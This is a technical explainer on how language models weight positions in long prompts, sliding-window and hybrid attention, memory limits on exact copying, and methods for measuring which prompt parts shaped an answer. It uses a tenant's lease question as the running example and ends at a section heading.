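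The researchers then disrupted the layers that had strong sinks on the first token. This removed the primacy effect in free recall and lowered accuracy across the list, while accuracy on the running-span task barely fell. Disabling whole layers is a crude test, because they may also do other things. But disrupting attention at other positions harmed recall only near those positions, which makes it more likely that the sinks matter for recalling a whole list. The effect was much weaker in the Llama model. On a more realistic task of filling in missing symbols, disrupting the sinks made no significant difference to Llama's performance unless its training had combined both kinds of demand.

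Lists of 64 nouns are very different from a lease or a long chat, but the study shows that changing the training task can reverse the direction of a position effect in the same design.

### Which explanation fits a given model?

The explanations are more compatible than they first appear. The GPT-2 models had the same causal mask and residual connections in every task, but they showed primacy after one kind of training and recency after another, so the design alone can't determine the curve. The training task alone can't determine it either, since T5 and the recurrent network learned the same task and had different curves. Most plausibly, the design gives a model an initial bias toward some positions, and training then strengthens, weakens or reverses that bias depending on what it rewards.

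Researchers disagree about how much of the initial U shape survives training. Chowdhury believes standard training can't flatten it without a special effort to reward use of the middle. The trained version of Qwen2-0.5B supports this, but it is one very small model, and larger models tested since then recall facts from the middle quite well.

An experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that position bias in the attention weights doesn't fully explain even a severe recency effect. They used a version of Llama 2 that found the right document in only 35.8 percent of long prompts. When they sorted the documents so that those with the most attention weight came last, accuracy rose to 47.2 percent. Correcting the weights for position before sorting raised it to 55.8 percent. But sorting five times without the correction raised it to 70.7 percent, so the correction closed only 37 percent of the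 gap between one round of sorting and five. The correction may have estimated the bias poorly, even though the researchers tuned it on the same questions for which they reported results.

All the experiments that separated these explanations changed or read something inside a model. The researchers used random weights, trained new models, disabled layers, scaled the output of attention, or measured tiny changes in internal vectors. Someone with a downloadable model and a good graphics card can repeat most of this, and even training a small GPT-2 on word lists is affordable. A user of ChatGPT or Claude can do none of it. They can measure the recency curve precisely, but a residual connection, a distance penalty, and a training set full of questions about recent text could all produce the same curve.

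### Recall beyond a sliding window

A tester might hope to learn more from how far back a model can recall text than from the shape of the curve. If a model can return a code from 100,000 tokens back, its attention would seem to cover at least that distance.

This doesn't follow for models with **sliding-window attention**, in which each layer covers only a fixed number of recent tokens. Mistral 7B v0.1, an open model from 2023, has a window of 4,096 tokens, which includes the current one. At position 10,000, a layer can draw directly on positions 5,905 to 10,000. But the vector at position 5,905 may already contain information that an earlier layer took from position 1,810. The layers can therefore pass information along like runners in a relay. With $L$ layers and a window of $W$ tokens, the greatest possible reach is

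$$L(W-1)=32\times 4{,}095=131{,}040 \text{ tokens}$$

Recall beyond 4,096 tokens can rule out some designs, but it would not prove that any layer attends to the whole text. A model that returns a random code from 200,000 tokens back, without help from storage or a summary, can't consist of only 32 layers that each have a 4,096-token window.

In practice the relay is often much weaker than the formula suggests. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, hid a five-digit key at different distances from the end of a prompt and asked Mistral 7B v0.1 for it. The model returned it in all 72 trials that placed the key at most 4,089 tokens from the end. It failed in all 62 trials where the key was 4,098 or more tokens away, often answering with a sequence such as "1234567890".

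The researchers then turned the window off without changing the weights, so that every layer could attend to the whole prompt. In prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the model found the key at every distance they tried. The window was therefore the cause, since the same weights could retrieve the key without it. At 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, however, the model without the window produced nonsense in all 30 trials, even when the key was fairly close to the question, probably because the distances were longer than any in its training. With the window on, it still found the keys inside the window.

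The full text reached the model every time, but a user who got the first result in a chat application would almost certainly blame rolling deletion, because deletion would produce the same sharp boundary. Token counts from an API could show that the application hadn't cut the text, but not whether the model has a sliding window or fails at that distance for some other reason.

MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* gives two reasons for the weak relay. Each step mixes the information with that of many other tokens, and residual connections limit attention to a small share of each layer's result. According to the post, if that share is 5 percent, the influence of distant text drops below 1 percent after about one and a half windows, however many layers the model has.

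The claim about layers seems too strong. A model with more layers has more chances to pass information along, and the estimate appears to leave this out. Under the same assumptions, with 32 layers and even attention within each window, about 7 percent of all influence would still come from text more than two windows back. A model could learn to use even that small share.

*Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) found that some models can use information about earlier text after its keys and values are no longer stored. Five models processed a text in order while storing the keys and values of only the latest 512 tokens. A secret code near the start eventually dropped out of this store, but later tokens could still carry information about it. The models then had to choose the code from four options, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

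When the code was just far enough back to be unavailable, Mistral 7B chose correctly in 97 percent of trials, Muse Glimmer, a 2026 model from Meta, in 100 percent, and Qwen2.5-0.5B in 32 percent. When the researchers discarded the stored values and recomputed them from the last 512 tokens of text, accuracy across the models was close to chance. The successes must therefore have come from information that later tokens had carried forward.

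This need not contradict the other Mistral result, because choosing one of four single tokens is much easier than writing out a five-digit number. A faint trace of the code could be enough for the first task but not for the second. The store was also eight times smaller than Mistral's normal window, and the team used a version of the model further trained to follow instructions. Their hardest test put at least 512 tokens between the definition of the code and the code itself, then pushed the code out of the store as well. Mistral's accuracy fell to 40 percent and Muse Glimmer's to 63 percent.

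### Hybrid models

Many newer models combine sliding windows with full attention, which makes distant recall even less informative about any one layer. Muse Glimmer repeats a pattern of three layers with 2,048-token windows followed by one layer that covers the whole text. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model that begins with a full-attention layer and adds another after every three window layers. In that model, each window layer receives vectors that already contain information from the entire prompt, so distant information doesn't have to pass from window to window through many layers.

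If such a model recalls a clause from the start of a long lease, the tester learns that information from the clause can reach the answer by at least one route. A model could do this with full attention in every layer or in only one layer out of four. InfiX-V1's developers found that replacing three quarters of the full-attention layers with window layers made the model worse, but that giving the window layers more capacity largely solved the problem. When developers make up for a cheaper design's weaknesses this well, the design also becomes harder to detect from outside.

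Ordinary tests can miss a far more drastic change. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues limited attention in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 64 tokens, including the first four as sinks, without further training. The model's average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell only from 72.5 to 71.8, so a user who mostly asked short factual questions might not notice the change. But its score on school maths problems that required a written solution fell from 50.8 to 2.7. With a 128-token limit, its score on one test of finding a hidden fact fell from 100 percent in prompts of about 500 tokens to 9 percent in prompts of 4,000.

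### What exact copying can rule out

Behavior does set a lower bound on one internal property, how much information the model stores about its input. Recurrent models compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size. If such a model can repeat a long random string exactly, its state must be large enough to hold the string.

A random decimal digit contains $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits of information. There are $10^n$ possible strings of $n$ digits, and a memory of $b$ bits can be in at most $2^b$ different states. If there are more strings than states, some strings must leave the memory in the same state, and the model can't give the right answer for all of them. The chance of copying a random string exactly is therefore at most

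$$\frac{2^b}{10^n}$$

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the general version of this limit for any model with a fixed-size state. The limit holds regardless of how many parameters the model has or how cleverly it processes the text, because a new random string can't be in its training data. Their example is a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers, or 32,000 bits, which can hold about 9,630 random digits. If a model correctly copies 10,000 random digits, a tester can safely rule out a state of that size.

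The string has to be random, since a model could store a repeating pattern in very little space. The tester also has to make sure the model doesn't copy the string with a programming tool or reread it from a file.

This test can only rule out memories far smaller than those of real models. Mistral's sliding window is a useful comparison because it also stores a fixed amount. Kannekanti and colleagues found that its stored keys and values stayed at 512 MiB from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. That is roughly 4.3 billion bits, enough in principle for 1.3 billion random digits. If a token holds three digits, a context window of a million tokens holds only three million. Copying all of them perfectly would only rule out memories smaller than about 1.25 megabytes, which is less than Mistral uses for ten tokens.

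A reply couldn't contain three million digits anyway, given limits such as GPT-6 Astra's 128,000 output tokens. The tester could instead ask for short pieces from random places in the string, using separate requests that each end with the question. A recurrent model processes the string before the question, so it can't store only the piece that the tester will ask for.

The limit on fixed memory doesn't apply to a hybrid model if even one layer has full attention, because that layer stores more keys and values as the text gets longer. In Nvidia's Nemotron-H models, most layers are recurrent, but some have full attention. If such a model copied a string perfectly, that would not be evidence that its recurrent layers had stored the string.

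Models fail to copy much more often than the limit requires. Jelassi and colleagues trained small models to repeat strings of up to 300 letters, and transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. When they trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones, the accuracy of Mamba, a recurrent design, fell to zero almost immediately, while transformers' accuracy declined much more slowly. They also gave existing models a phone book in the prompt and asked for one number from it. Pythia, a family of transformers, did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text.

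A phone-book test might help a user guess which of two models has a fixed-size state, but it can't confirm the guess. Mistral had room for more than a billion digits but still couldn't return five digits that were just outside its window.

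## Can a user measure which parts of a prompt shaped the answer?

A user who can't identify a model's design can still measure how a piece of text affects the reply by changing that piece, keeping everything else the same and comparing the answers. Researchers call this context attribution.

Suppose the tenant wants to know whether clause 7 of the lease made the chatbot answer "sixty days". Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ the same prompt without clause 7, and $A$ any reply that gives the notice period as sixty days. The influence of the deletion is

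$$I = P(A \mid x) - P(A \mid x')$$

If 19 of 20 replies to the original prompt give sixty days as the answer, but only 2 of 20 do after the user deletes clause 7, the estimated influence is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.08. This estimate applies only to deleting the clause and to that answer. Rewriting the clause or measuring the reply's tone could give a different number.

With log-probabilities, one request per version can replace the twenty if the answer is one token. Most users have to count replies instead, and counting exact matches doesn't work for long replies. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model will produce that exact reply about once in 38,000 attempts. The tester therefore has to count something simpler, such as replies that contain a certain fact, or score how similar each new reply is to the original.

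In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues compared several similarity scores with log-probabilities on small models that summarize news or answer questions. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts, gave the closest results to log-probabilities. The researchers still recommend log-probabilities when a model provides them. Similarity scores also need a baseline, because replies differ even when the prompt stays the same.

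### Deleting or replacing one part

Deletion is the simplest test, and it needs only text. But it changes more than the information in the prompt:

- **Length and position.** Deleting a ten-page appendix from the middle of a prompt shortens the prompt and brings the earlier pages ten pages closer to the question. Either change could affect recall.
- **Odd text.** If the lease jumps from clause 6 to clause 8, or says "as stated above" when nothing is, the model may respond to the gap.
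- **Cues.** A heading such as "Ending the tenancy" may help the model find the notice period without stating it. Deleting the heading could then change the answer although the evidence is still there. In the extreme case, deleting the question makes the answer disappear, but the question was never evidence for sixty days.

Replacing clause 7 with a clause about parking that has the same number of tokens solves the first problem and most of the second. The new clause's content can also affect the answer, so the tester should try several replacements and average the results.

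A third option is to change only the value, for example from sixty days to forty-seven. This leaves the length, grammar and cues almost untouched. If the replies now give forty-seven days, clause 7 almost certainly supplied the number, because the model is very unlikely to have guessed it. This test can also distinguish evidence from cues. If deleting a sentence changes the answer, but rewriting its facts never makes the answer match them, the sentence probably worked as a cue.

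### Shortening the context step by step

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, varied how much preceding text a model received. They had it predict the same token from only the last token of context, then the last two, and so on up to 1,023. They compared each prediction with the one from the longest context:

$$D(c) = \sum_{w} p_{\max}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\max}(w)}{p_c(w)}$$

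Here $p_c(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ given the last $c$ tokens, and $p_{\max}(w)$ is its probability given the longest context. The sum covers the whole vocabulary and measures how much information the shorter context loses. A token's importance score is how much $D$ drops when the context grows to include it.

One of their examples is a scene from a novel in which an owl swoops through a dining room window. Two sentences later, a guest turns out to be mortally afraid of "birds". As the context grew to include "owl" and "swooped", the models' predictions for that last word moved sharply toward their final values.

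In tests of two versions of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J on eight English documents, about 20,700 tokens in all, most of the improvement in prediction came as the context grew from 8 to 256 tokens. Proper nouns were an exception, because GPT-J kept getting better at predicting them as the context grew. They were the hardest kind of word to predict from short contexts, but beyond 162 tokens GPT-J predicted them better than common nouns. These results are averages over ordinary text, so they don't mean that a question about a lease needs only 256 tokens.

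A high score means that a token adds something to the text after it, not that the token matters by itself. If the lease states the notice period on pages 2 and 20, this method gives nearly all the credit to page 20, because page 20 is already in the context when the method reaches page 2.

Cutting text at an arbitrary point was reasonable for these models because their training data consisted of chunks that could start anywhere in a document. A chat model's input normally includes a system prompt and markers for each turn, so the tenant can keep those and the question unchanged and shorten only the lease. The original metric also requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which is more than commercial APIs report. If the API returns only text, the tenant can send the last page of the lease, then the last two, and so on, and look for the length at which the share of correct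 answers jumps.

A related method measures how quickly the effect of one word fades. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, replaced single words in 600-word passages with other likely words. They then recorded how much the response of each unit inside the model changed at later positions. If $a$ is a unit's response to the original text, $a^{*}$ its response after the swap, and $k$ the position of the swapped word, the **integration window** is the average change at distance $\Delta$:

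$$\theta(\Delta) = \operatorname{mean}\,\bigl|\,a(k+\Delta) - a^{*}(k+\Delta)\,\bigr|$$

In GPT-2, LLaMA and RoBERTa, the effect of a swap shrank with distance. A mixture of two curves fitted the decline best:

$$\frac{\theta(\Delta)}{\theta(0)} \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

Here $a$ is a fitted rate, not a response as above. The exponential part fades quickly, halving with every word at the median rate in GPT-2's sixth layer. The power-law part lasts much longer, especially in later layers. A hundred words after the swap, it is down to about 1 percent of its starting value in layer 3 but about 9 percent in layer 12. In later layers the effect also dropped at the end of a sentence, even though the researchers had removed all punctuation.

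The paper calls this a black-box method because it needs no gradients and no knowledge of the architecture. But the method reads the activity of units inside the model, so a chat user can't run it. A user can make the same swaps and compare the replies, which would show the effect on the answer but not how that effect changes from layer to layer.

### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

Deleting one sentence at a time uses requests inefficiently. Suppose the tenant has 160 requests for a 15-sentence prompt. The original and the 15 versions missing one sentence would get ten runs each. If every request instead deletes a random half of the sentences, each sentence is present in about 80 requests and absent from about 80, so every request provides information about every sentence. But the model then never receives anything close to the full prompt.

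Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, made this approach practical for language models. ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences and calculates how likely the model would be to write its original reply from what remains. It then fits a linear model that predicts this likelihood from the sentences present:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The value $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight $w_i$ is that sentence's score. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. As a result, ContextCite needs few requests. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

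The researchers tested ContextCite on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets of questions and news articles. Deleting its highest-scoring sentences lowered the probability of the original statement at least as much as deleting those picked by other methods, including one-at-a-time deletion. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the text, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential part more than 95 percent of the time.

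ContextCite's scores are meant to identify the text that led to a statement, whereas the citations that many chatbots add to their replies point to text that supports it. If the chatbot misreads the clause on pets and gives the wrong notice period, no clause supports the answer, but deleting parts of the prompt can still show that the pet clause caused it.

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed reply after each deletion, and a chat window doesn't show that probability. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) tested its own method through commercial APIs that returned only token log-probabilities, but had to run ContextCite on a local machine.

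Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, worked with text alone. They adapted LIME, an older method that also fits a linear model to random deletions, to score how much the new replies differ from the original. This took 1,000 requests for each prompt of about 15 sentences. They also trained a small, separate interpreter model to predict which sentences mattered. Training took 20,000 requests, as many as LIME uses for 20 prompts, but the trained interpreter needed no further requests.

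To compare methods, they had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They gave the model only the facts a method had selected, then only the remaining facts, and measured how well each new biography supported a sentence from the original. The table shows the difference between the two scores, so higher is better.

| How the facts were selected | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
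| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words in the facts and the reply | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME did slightly better than the interpreter, so the interpreter's main advantage is its lower cost. Rezaee and colleagues write that the interpreter did better than the models' own explanations, but in these results that is true only for Llama, and Gemma's explanations scored highest of all. Asking a model which sentences it used is therefore a reasonable way to choose which ones to test, but it doesn't replace testing them.

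Far fewer than 1,000 requests may be enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using, for example, at most ten changed prompts per sentence, and changing only a few sentences at a time. They tested this on Flan-UL2, which they could reach only through an API. They removed the parts that each method ranked highest and measured how much the model's summary changed. One-at-a-time testing scored only 11 to 14 percent lower than their best method, so it is a good first choice for a user with a short prompt.

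For longer prompts, someone with access to the model's internals can estimate the effect of deleting each part with much less computation. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that, under a stability condition, the number of model runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't have to grow with the prompt's length. Their algorithm uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the model. A user who can only send and receive text still needs at least one request per part for exact results.

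The table compares what each method requires for a prompt of 15 sentences. A tester who can see only the output text has to send each version in the first two rows several times.

| Method | Access | Versions of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or replace one sentence at a time | Text | 16, including the original |
| Shorten the context sentence by sentence | Text, or all token probabilities for the original metric | 16, including the original |
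| ContextCite | Probability of a fixed reply | 32 to 256 in the published tests |
| Text-only LIME | Text | 1,000 |
| Trained interpreter | Text | None, after 20,000 training requests |

### When a fact appears twice

Suppose the lease gives the notice period in clause 7 and again on a summary page. The chance of a correct answer is 0.98 with both copies, 0.97 with just one and 0.05 with neither. Deleting either copy alone lowers the chance by only 0.01. A tenant who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though the answer depends almost entirely on having at least one of them.

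The tenant would probably not detect even the 0.01 difference between 0.98 and 0.97, since by the formula from the position test, that would take about 3,800 trials of each version. The drop to 0.05 would be obvious after a handful of trials.

The **Shapley value**, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed, gives a very different answer. It adds the parts to an empty prompt one by one, records how much each part improves the result, and averages over every possible order. For a set of parts $X$, the value of part $i$ is

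$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq X \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|X|-|S|-1)!}{|X|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the chance of a correct answer when the prompt contains only the parts in $S$. Two copies can come in only two orders. If clause 7 comes first, it raises the chance from 0.05 to 0.97, a gain of 0.92. If it comes second, it adds 0.01. Its value is therefore

$$\frac{0.92 + 0.01}{2} = 0.465$$

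The summary gets the same. Together they get 0.93, which is exactly the difference between having both copies and having neither.

Single deletion makes the opposite mistake, assigning too much credit in total, when the answer needs two facts together. In a lease, for example, one clause might set the notice at two rental periods and another might define a rental period as four weeks. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a case in which two parts are worth 0 separately and 1 together. Deleting either part loses the full value, so each gets a credit of 1 and the total is 2. The Shapley value gives each part one half.

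Exact Shapley values require testing every combination of prompt parts, which quickly becomes impractical. Two parts have four combinations, but 15 sentences have 32,768. Because replies vary randomly, a tester who measures the same combination twice may also get 0.97 and then 0.94, and the scores then no longer add up to the total. Naudot and colleagues point out that taking more samples reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Measuring each combination once and reusing the result removes it, but can make the model seem less random than it is.

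A linear fit to random deletions also divides the credit between the copies. If all four combinations are equally common and the fit uses plain probabilities, each copy gets 0.465 here too. But the fitted model would predict a 121 percent chance of a correct answer with both copies and 28 percent with neither. A fit on ContextCite's logarithmic scale can't produce impossible values, but it would still predict 19 percent with neither copy, when the true figure is 5 percent.

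Scoring each copy separately misses the interaction between them, which the tenant can calculate from the four rates: 0.98 − 0.97 − 0.97 + 0.05 = −0.91. A large negative number means that the two parts are redundant. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) found that a method that includes interactions reproduced models' outputs 20 percent more faithfully than methods that score each part separately.

Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked a test sample of 154 questions about long reports, papers and slides. About a fifth relied on a fact that also appeared outside the place marked as its source. For financial reports, 14 of 26 questions did. They then took 32 questions with duplicated facts that GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly and hid the marked source. The model still answered 94 percent correctly. After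 they hid every known copy, it answered 53 percent correctly. Because that share is still high, a tester should always measure how often the model gets the answer with no evidence.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each part of a prompt by the information it adds to everything else in the prompt, so two exact copies both get zero. Their concern about duplicates is reasonable, since crediting every repetition could make one source look like several that agree. But the rule doesn't fit their own example, in which one person gives directions to a café and another repeats them. They argue that the first person should get most of the credit and the second almost none, but their formula would give both people none if the directions were identical.

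The right number depends on what the tenant wants to know. If the tenant wants to know whether clause 7 can be removed without harming the answer, the right number is 0.01. If the tenant wants to know whether the answer depends on the lease stating the notice period, the right number is 0.93, which comes from removing both copies together. The Shapley value is a fair way to divide that total, but 0.465 doesn't mean that the model took about half of its answer from each copy. The model could have used only the summary whenever both were present and still produced the same four rates. Yuan and colleagues also point out that hiding text can't show which copy the model read.

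The tenant could get a hint by writing "60 days" in one copy and "sixty days" in the other, then swapping the two forms in half of the trials. If the reply usually matches the form in clause 7, that copy influenced the reply's wording. The number itself could still have come from either copy.

### Hidden text and hidden reasoning

All these methods assume that the tester changes only one thing. In a chat application, the tenant controls only part of what the model receives. If the application searches an uploaded lease for relevant passages, deleting clause 7 may also change which other clauses it finds. The test then measures the deletion's effect on the whole product, including its search.

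Saved memory can create a duplicate that the tenant can't see. If the application has stored the notice period from an earlier chat, deleting clause 7 might lower the chance of a correct answer by only 0.01, just as with a second copy in the lease. A system prompt can also hide the clause's influence. If it includes an instruction to refer all questions about legal deadlines to a lawyer, the model won't give a notice period however clause 7 is worded, even if it uses the clause elsewhere in the reply.

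The precautions for marker tests also help here, and the tenant can repeat the test through an API. If clause 7 has a large influence in the API test but almost none in the application, a hidden copy is one likely reason, although the application may also use different model settings.

Hidden reasoning adds a step between the prompt and the reply. The model might copy "sixty days" into its reasoning and then write the answer from that copy. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) treat the sentences of a model's reasoning as possible sources of its answer, just like the sentences of a document. They use attention weights to estimate the effect of removing each sentence. A user can't remove sentences from reasoning that the company hides.

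Deleting clause 7 therefore measures its total effect, whether the model used the clause directly or through its reasoning. The deletion may also change that reasoning, because the model could then search the rest of the lease for a rule or fall back on the notice period that local law usually requires. If that period is also sixty days, the answer stays the same and clause 7 appears to have had no influence, although the model may have relied on it completely when it was there.

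## Does the part that shaped the answer also receive the most attention?

If deleting clause 7 makes "sixty days" disappear from the replies, the clause shaped the answer, but the tenant still can't tell whether it received a lot of attention. A passage can shape an answer with very little attention weight, or get most of the weight and contribute nothing to the answer.

### One attention head

Take a head that covers only two tokens. Token A has an attention weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, while token B has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers are enough here.) The head's output is

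$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1$$

All of it comes from B, which has a tenth of the attention. The table shows how the output responds to different changes.

| Change | New output |
|---|---|
| Double B's value, from 10 to 20 | 2 |
| Add 1 to B's value | 1.1 |
| Add 1 to A's value | 1.9 |
| Delete B | 0 |
| Delete A | 10 |

A added nothing to the output, but deleting it has by far the largest effect because softmax then gives B all the weight. Adding 1 to a token's value changes the output by exactly that token's attention weight, so A has nine times the influence of B for this kind of change. Which token mattered more therefore depends on what was changed. Rewriting a word in a real prompt is harder to interpret because it alters the word's key as well as its value, which also changes the attention weights.

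Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how far weight and contribution come apart in Llama 3.1 8B. A value vector has a direction as well as a length, so two tokens can reinforce each other or cancel out. The researchers therefore define the contribution of token $j$ to the output at position $i$ as

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

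where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector and $o_i$ the output. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the two-token example, B's contribution is 1 and A's is 0.

Attention weight alone explained 45 percent of the variance in contribution for tokens other than the first in a text, and adding direction raised this to 83 percent. When the first token was included, weight alone explained only 5.5 percent, because that token is often an attention sink.

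Cunningham and Muça Cirone then removed tokens from four models by setting their value vectors to zero. Removing the tokens with the largest contributions harmed the models' predictions more than removing those with the largest attention weights. However, this test favors their measure, because zeroing a token's value leaves the other tokens' attention weights in that layer unchanged. In the example, zeroing A's value would change nothing, but a chat user could only delete A from the text, which would raise the output tenfold.

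### Many heads and layers

Different heads can give the most weight to different text. Suppose one head gives clause 7 a weight of 0.6 and the clause on pets 0.1, while a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The pet clause then has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.35. But if only the first head affects the notice period in the reply, clause 7 had more influence on it despite its lower average.

Information also travels through intermediate tokens. Suppose the full stop after clause 7 gives "sixty" a weight of 0.5 in an early layer. In a later layer, the last token of the question gives the full stop a weight of 0.8 and "sixty" only 0.02. Multiplying the weights along each route gives 0.4 for the route through the full stop and 0.02 for the direct one. The later layer alone would show most of the attention on a punctuation mark and almost none on the number.

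The number of possible routes grows enormously with distance. According to *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026), a 28-layer model has 28 routes to the answer position from the token just before it, and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back.

### The debate of 2019

Before chatbots became popular, many papers explained a model's output with a heatmap that shaded each word by its attention weight. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether such heatmaps identify the words responsible for the output. Most of their models were recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and had a single attention layer on top. The tasks included classifying film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news stories.

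The first experiment compared two rankings of the words in each text, one by attention weight and one by how much the output changed when each word was deleted. On long film reviews the rank correlation was about 0.3, so the two rankings put roughly 65 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. On posts about baseball and hockey the correlation was close to zero for one class and 0.14 for the other. Rankings based on gradients generally agreed with the deletion rankings better than the attention rankings did.

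Attention weights matched gradients much more closely in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer. On the film reviews, the correlation was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 in the recurrent model. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every position, so the weight on a position doesn't reflect only the word there. Chat models have the same problem from the second layer on.

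"Attention is not Explanation" also tested what happens when the attention weights are changed directly. Shuffling the weights among the words often left the prediction almost the same. A second experiment searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction nearly unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the same probability that the review was negative. Predictions for patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because they depended on a few telling words in the patients' notes.

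Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had set those weights by hand, separately for each text, and no trained model had produced them. A classifier that reduces a review of 179 tokens to a single number will naturally reach the same number from many different weightings. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

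- **Equal weights.** They trained models with every attention weight fixed at the same value. On a task of sorting news articles, the score (F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model barely needs attention for a task, shuffling the weights proves little, so they dropped two news datasets from their other tests.
- **Random starts.** They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable for short film reviews but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so an unusual heatmap for those patients is less remarkable.
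- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the recurrent model's attention weights to a simple model that processed each word in isolation. On long film reviews this model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the borrowed ones. The borrowed weights therefore contained real information about which words mattered.
- **A trained rival.** They trained a complete second model to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, although the attention could not differ as much as in the hand-set version. As borrowed weights, the rival's attention was usually poor, with a score of 0.700 on the film reviews, but on a task about types of anemia it did as well as the original.

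The remaining disagreement was largely about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies what was responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can still offer a plausible explanation, and that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first false. They agreed that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful account.

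The tenant wants to know what changed the answer, so the stricter standard applies. By that standard, the trained rival casts serious doubt on heatmaps, because two working models gave nearly the same predictions with clearly different attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to know which input tokens mattered should use methods designed to measure that. Deletion is one such method, and chat users can do it themselves.

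### Moving attention on purpose

The 2019 experiments used classifiers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried something similar on small models that generate text. They focused on function words (articles, prepositions and, in their definition, punctuation marks), which may help carry information forward through a sentence. If the attention these words receive matters, giving them more of it should improve the model's predictions.

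The researchers added a bonus to the attention score of every function word before the softmax step, in every head and layer. The largest bonus raised the average attention weight on function words by 16 to 24 percent. The table shows the effect on predictions, in percentage points.

| Model | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant effect |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | No significant effect |
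| OPT-1.3B | Gains of up to 2.8 points at short distances, losses of up to 1.5 at longer ones, about zero overall |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | Losses of up to 5 points |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than driving it. They suggest that function words help through the information stored at their positions. In support, they found that adding commas at likely clause boundaries hurt predictions less than adding random words, though they put the random words in different places.

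The experiment has several limits. It confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, while many of the null results concern tokens 40 to 90 positions back. The LLaMA results rest on two runs per model, and the largest loss came with a much smaller bonus, for which the paper doesn't report how far attention moved. All the models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters and no chat training. A uniform bonus could help in some heads and hurt in others.

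Function words seldom contain the answer, so finding that extra attention to "of" has no effect is very weak evidence about what extra attention to clause 7 would do.

Dangal and Shakya's other evidence is weaker than they suggest. They gave models four made-up names and tested whether the right one ranked above the other three. With the name 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84 percent of trials and LLaMA 3.2 1B in 58.5 percent. They write that this is the opposite of what one would expect from fading attention. But by their own figures, average attention at that distance fell by 82 percent in OPT and 90 percent in LLaMA, so the model whose attention faded less also recalled more. Their stronger evidence is that both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, although attention had faded, but the spacing between the names also changed with the distance.

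### Predicting influence from attention

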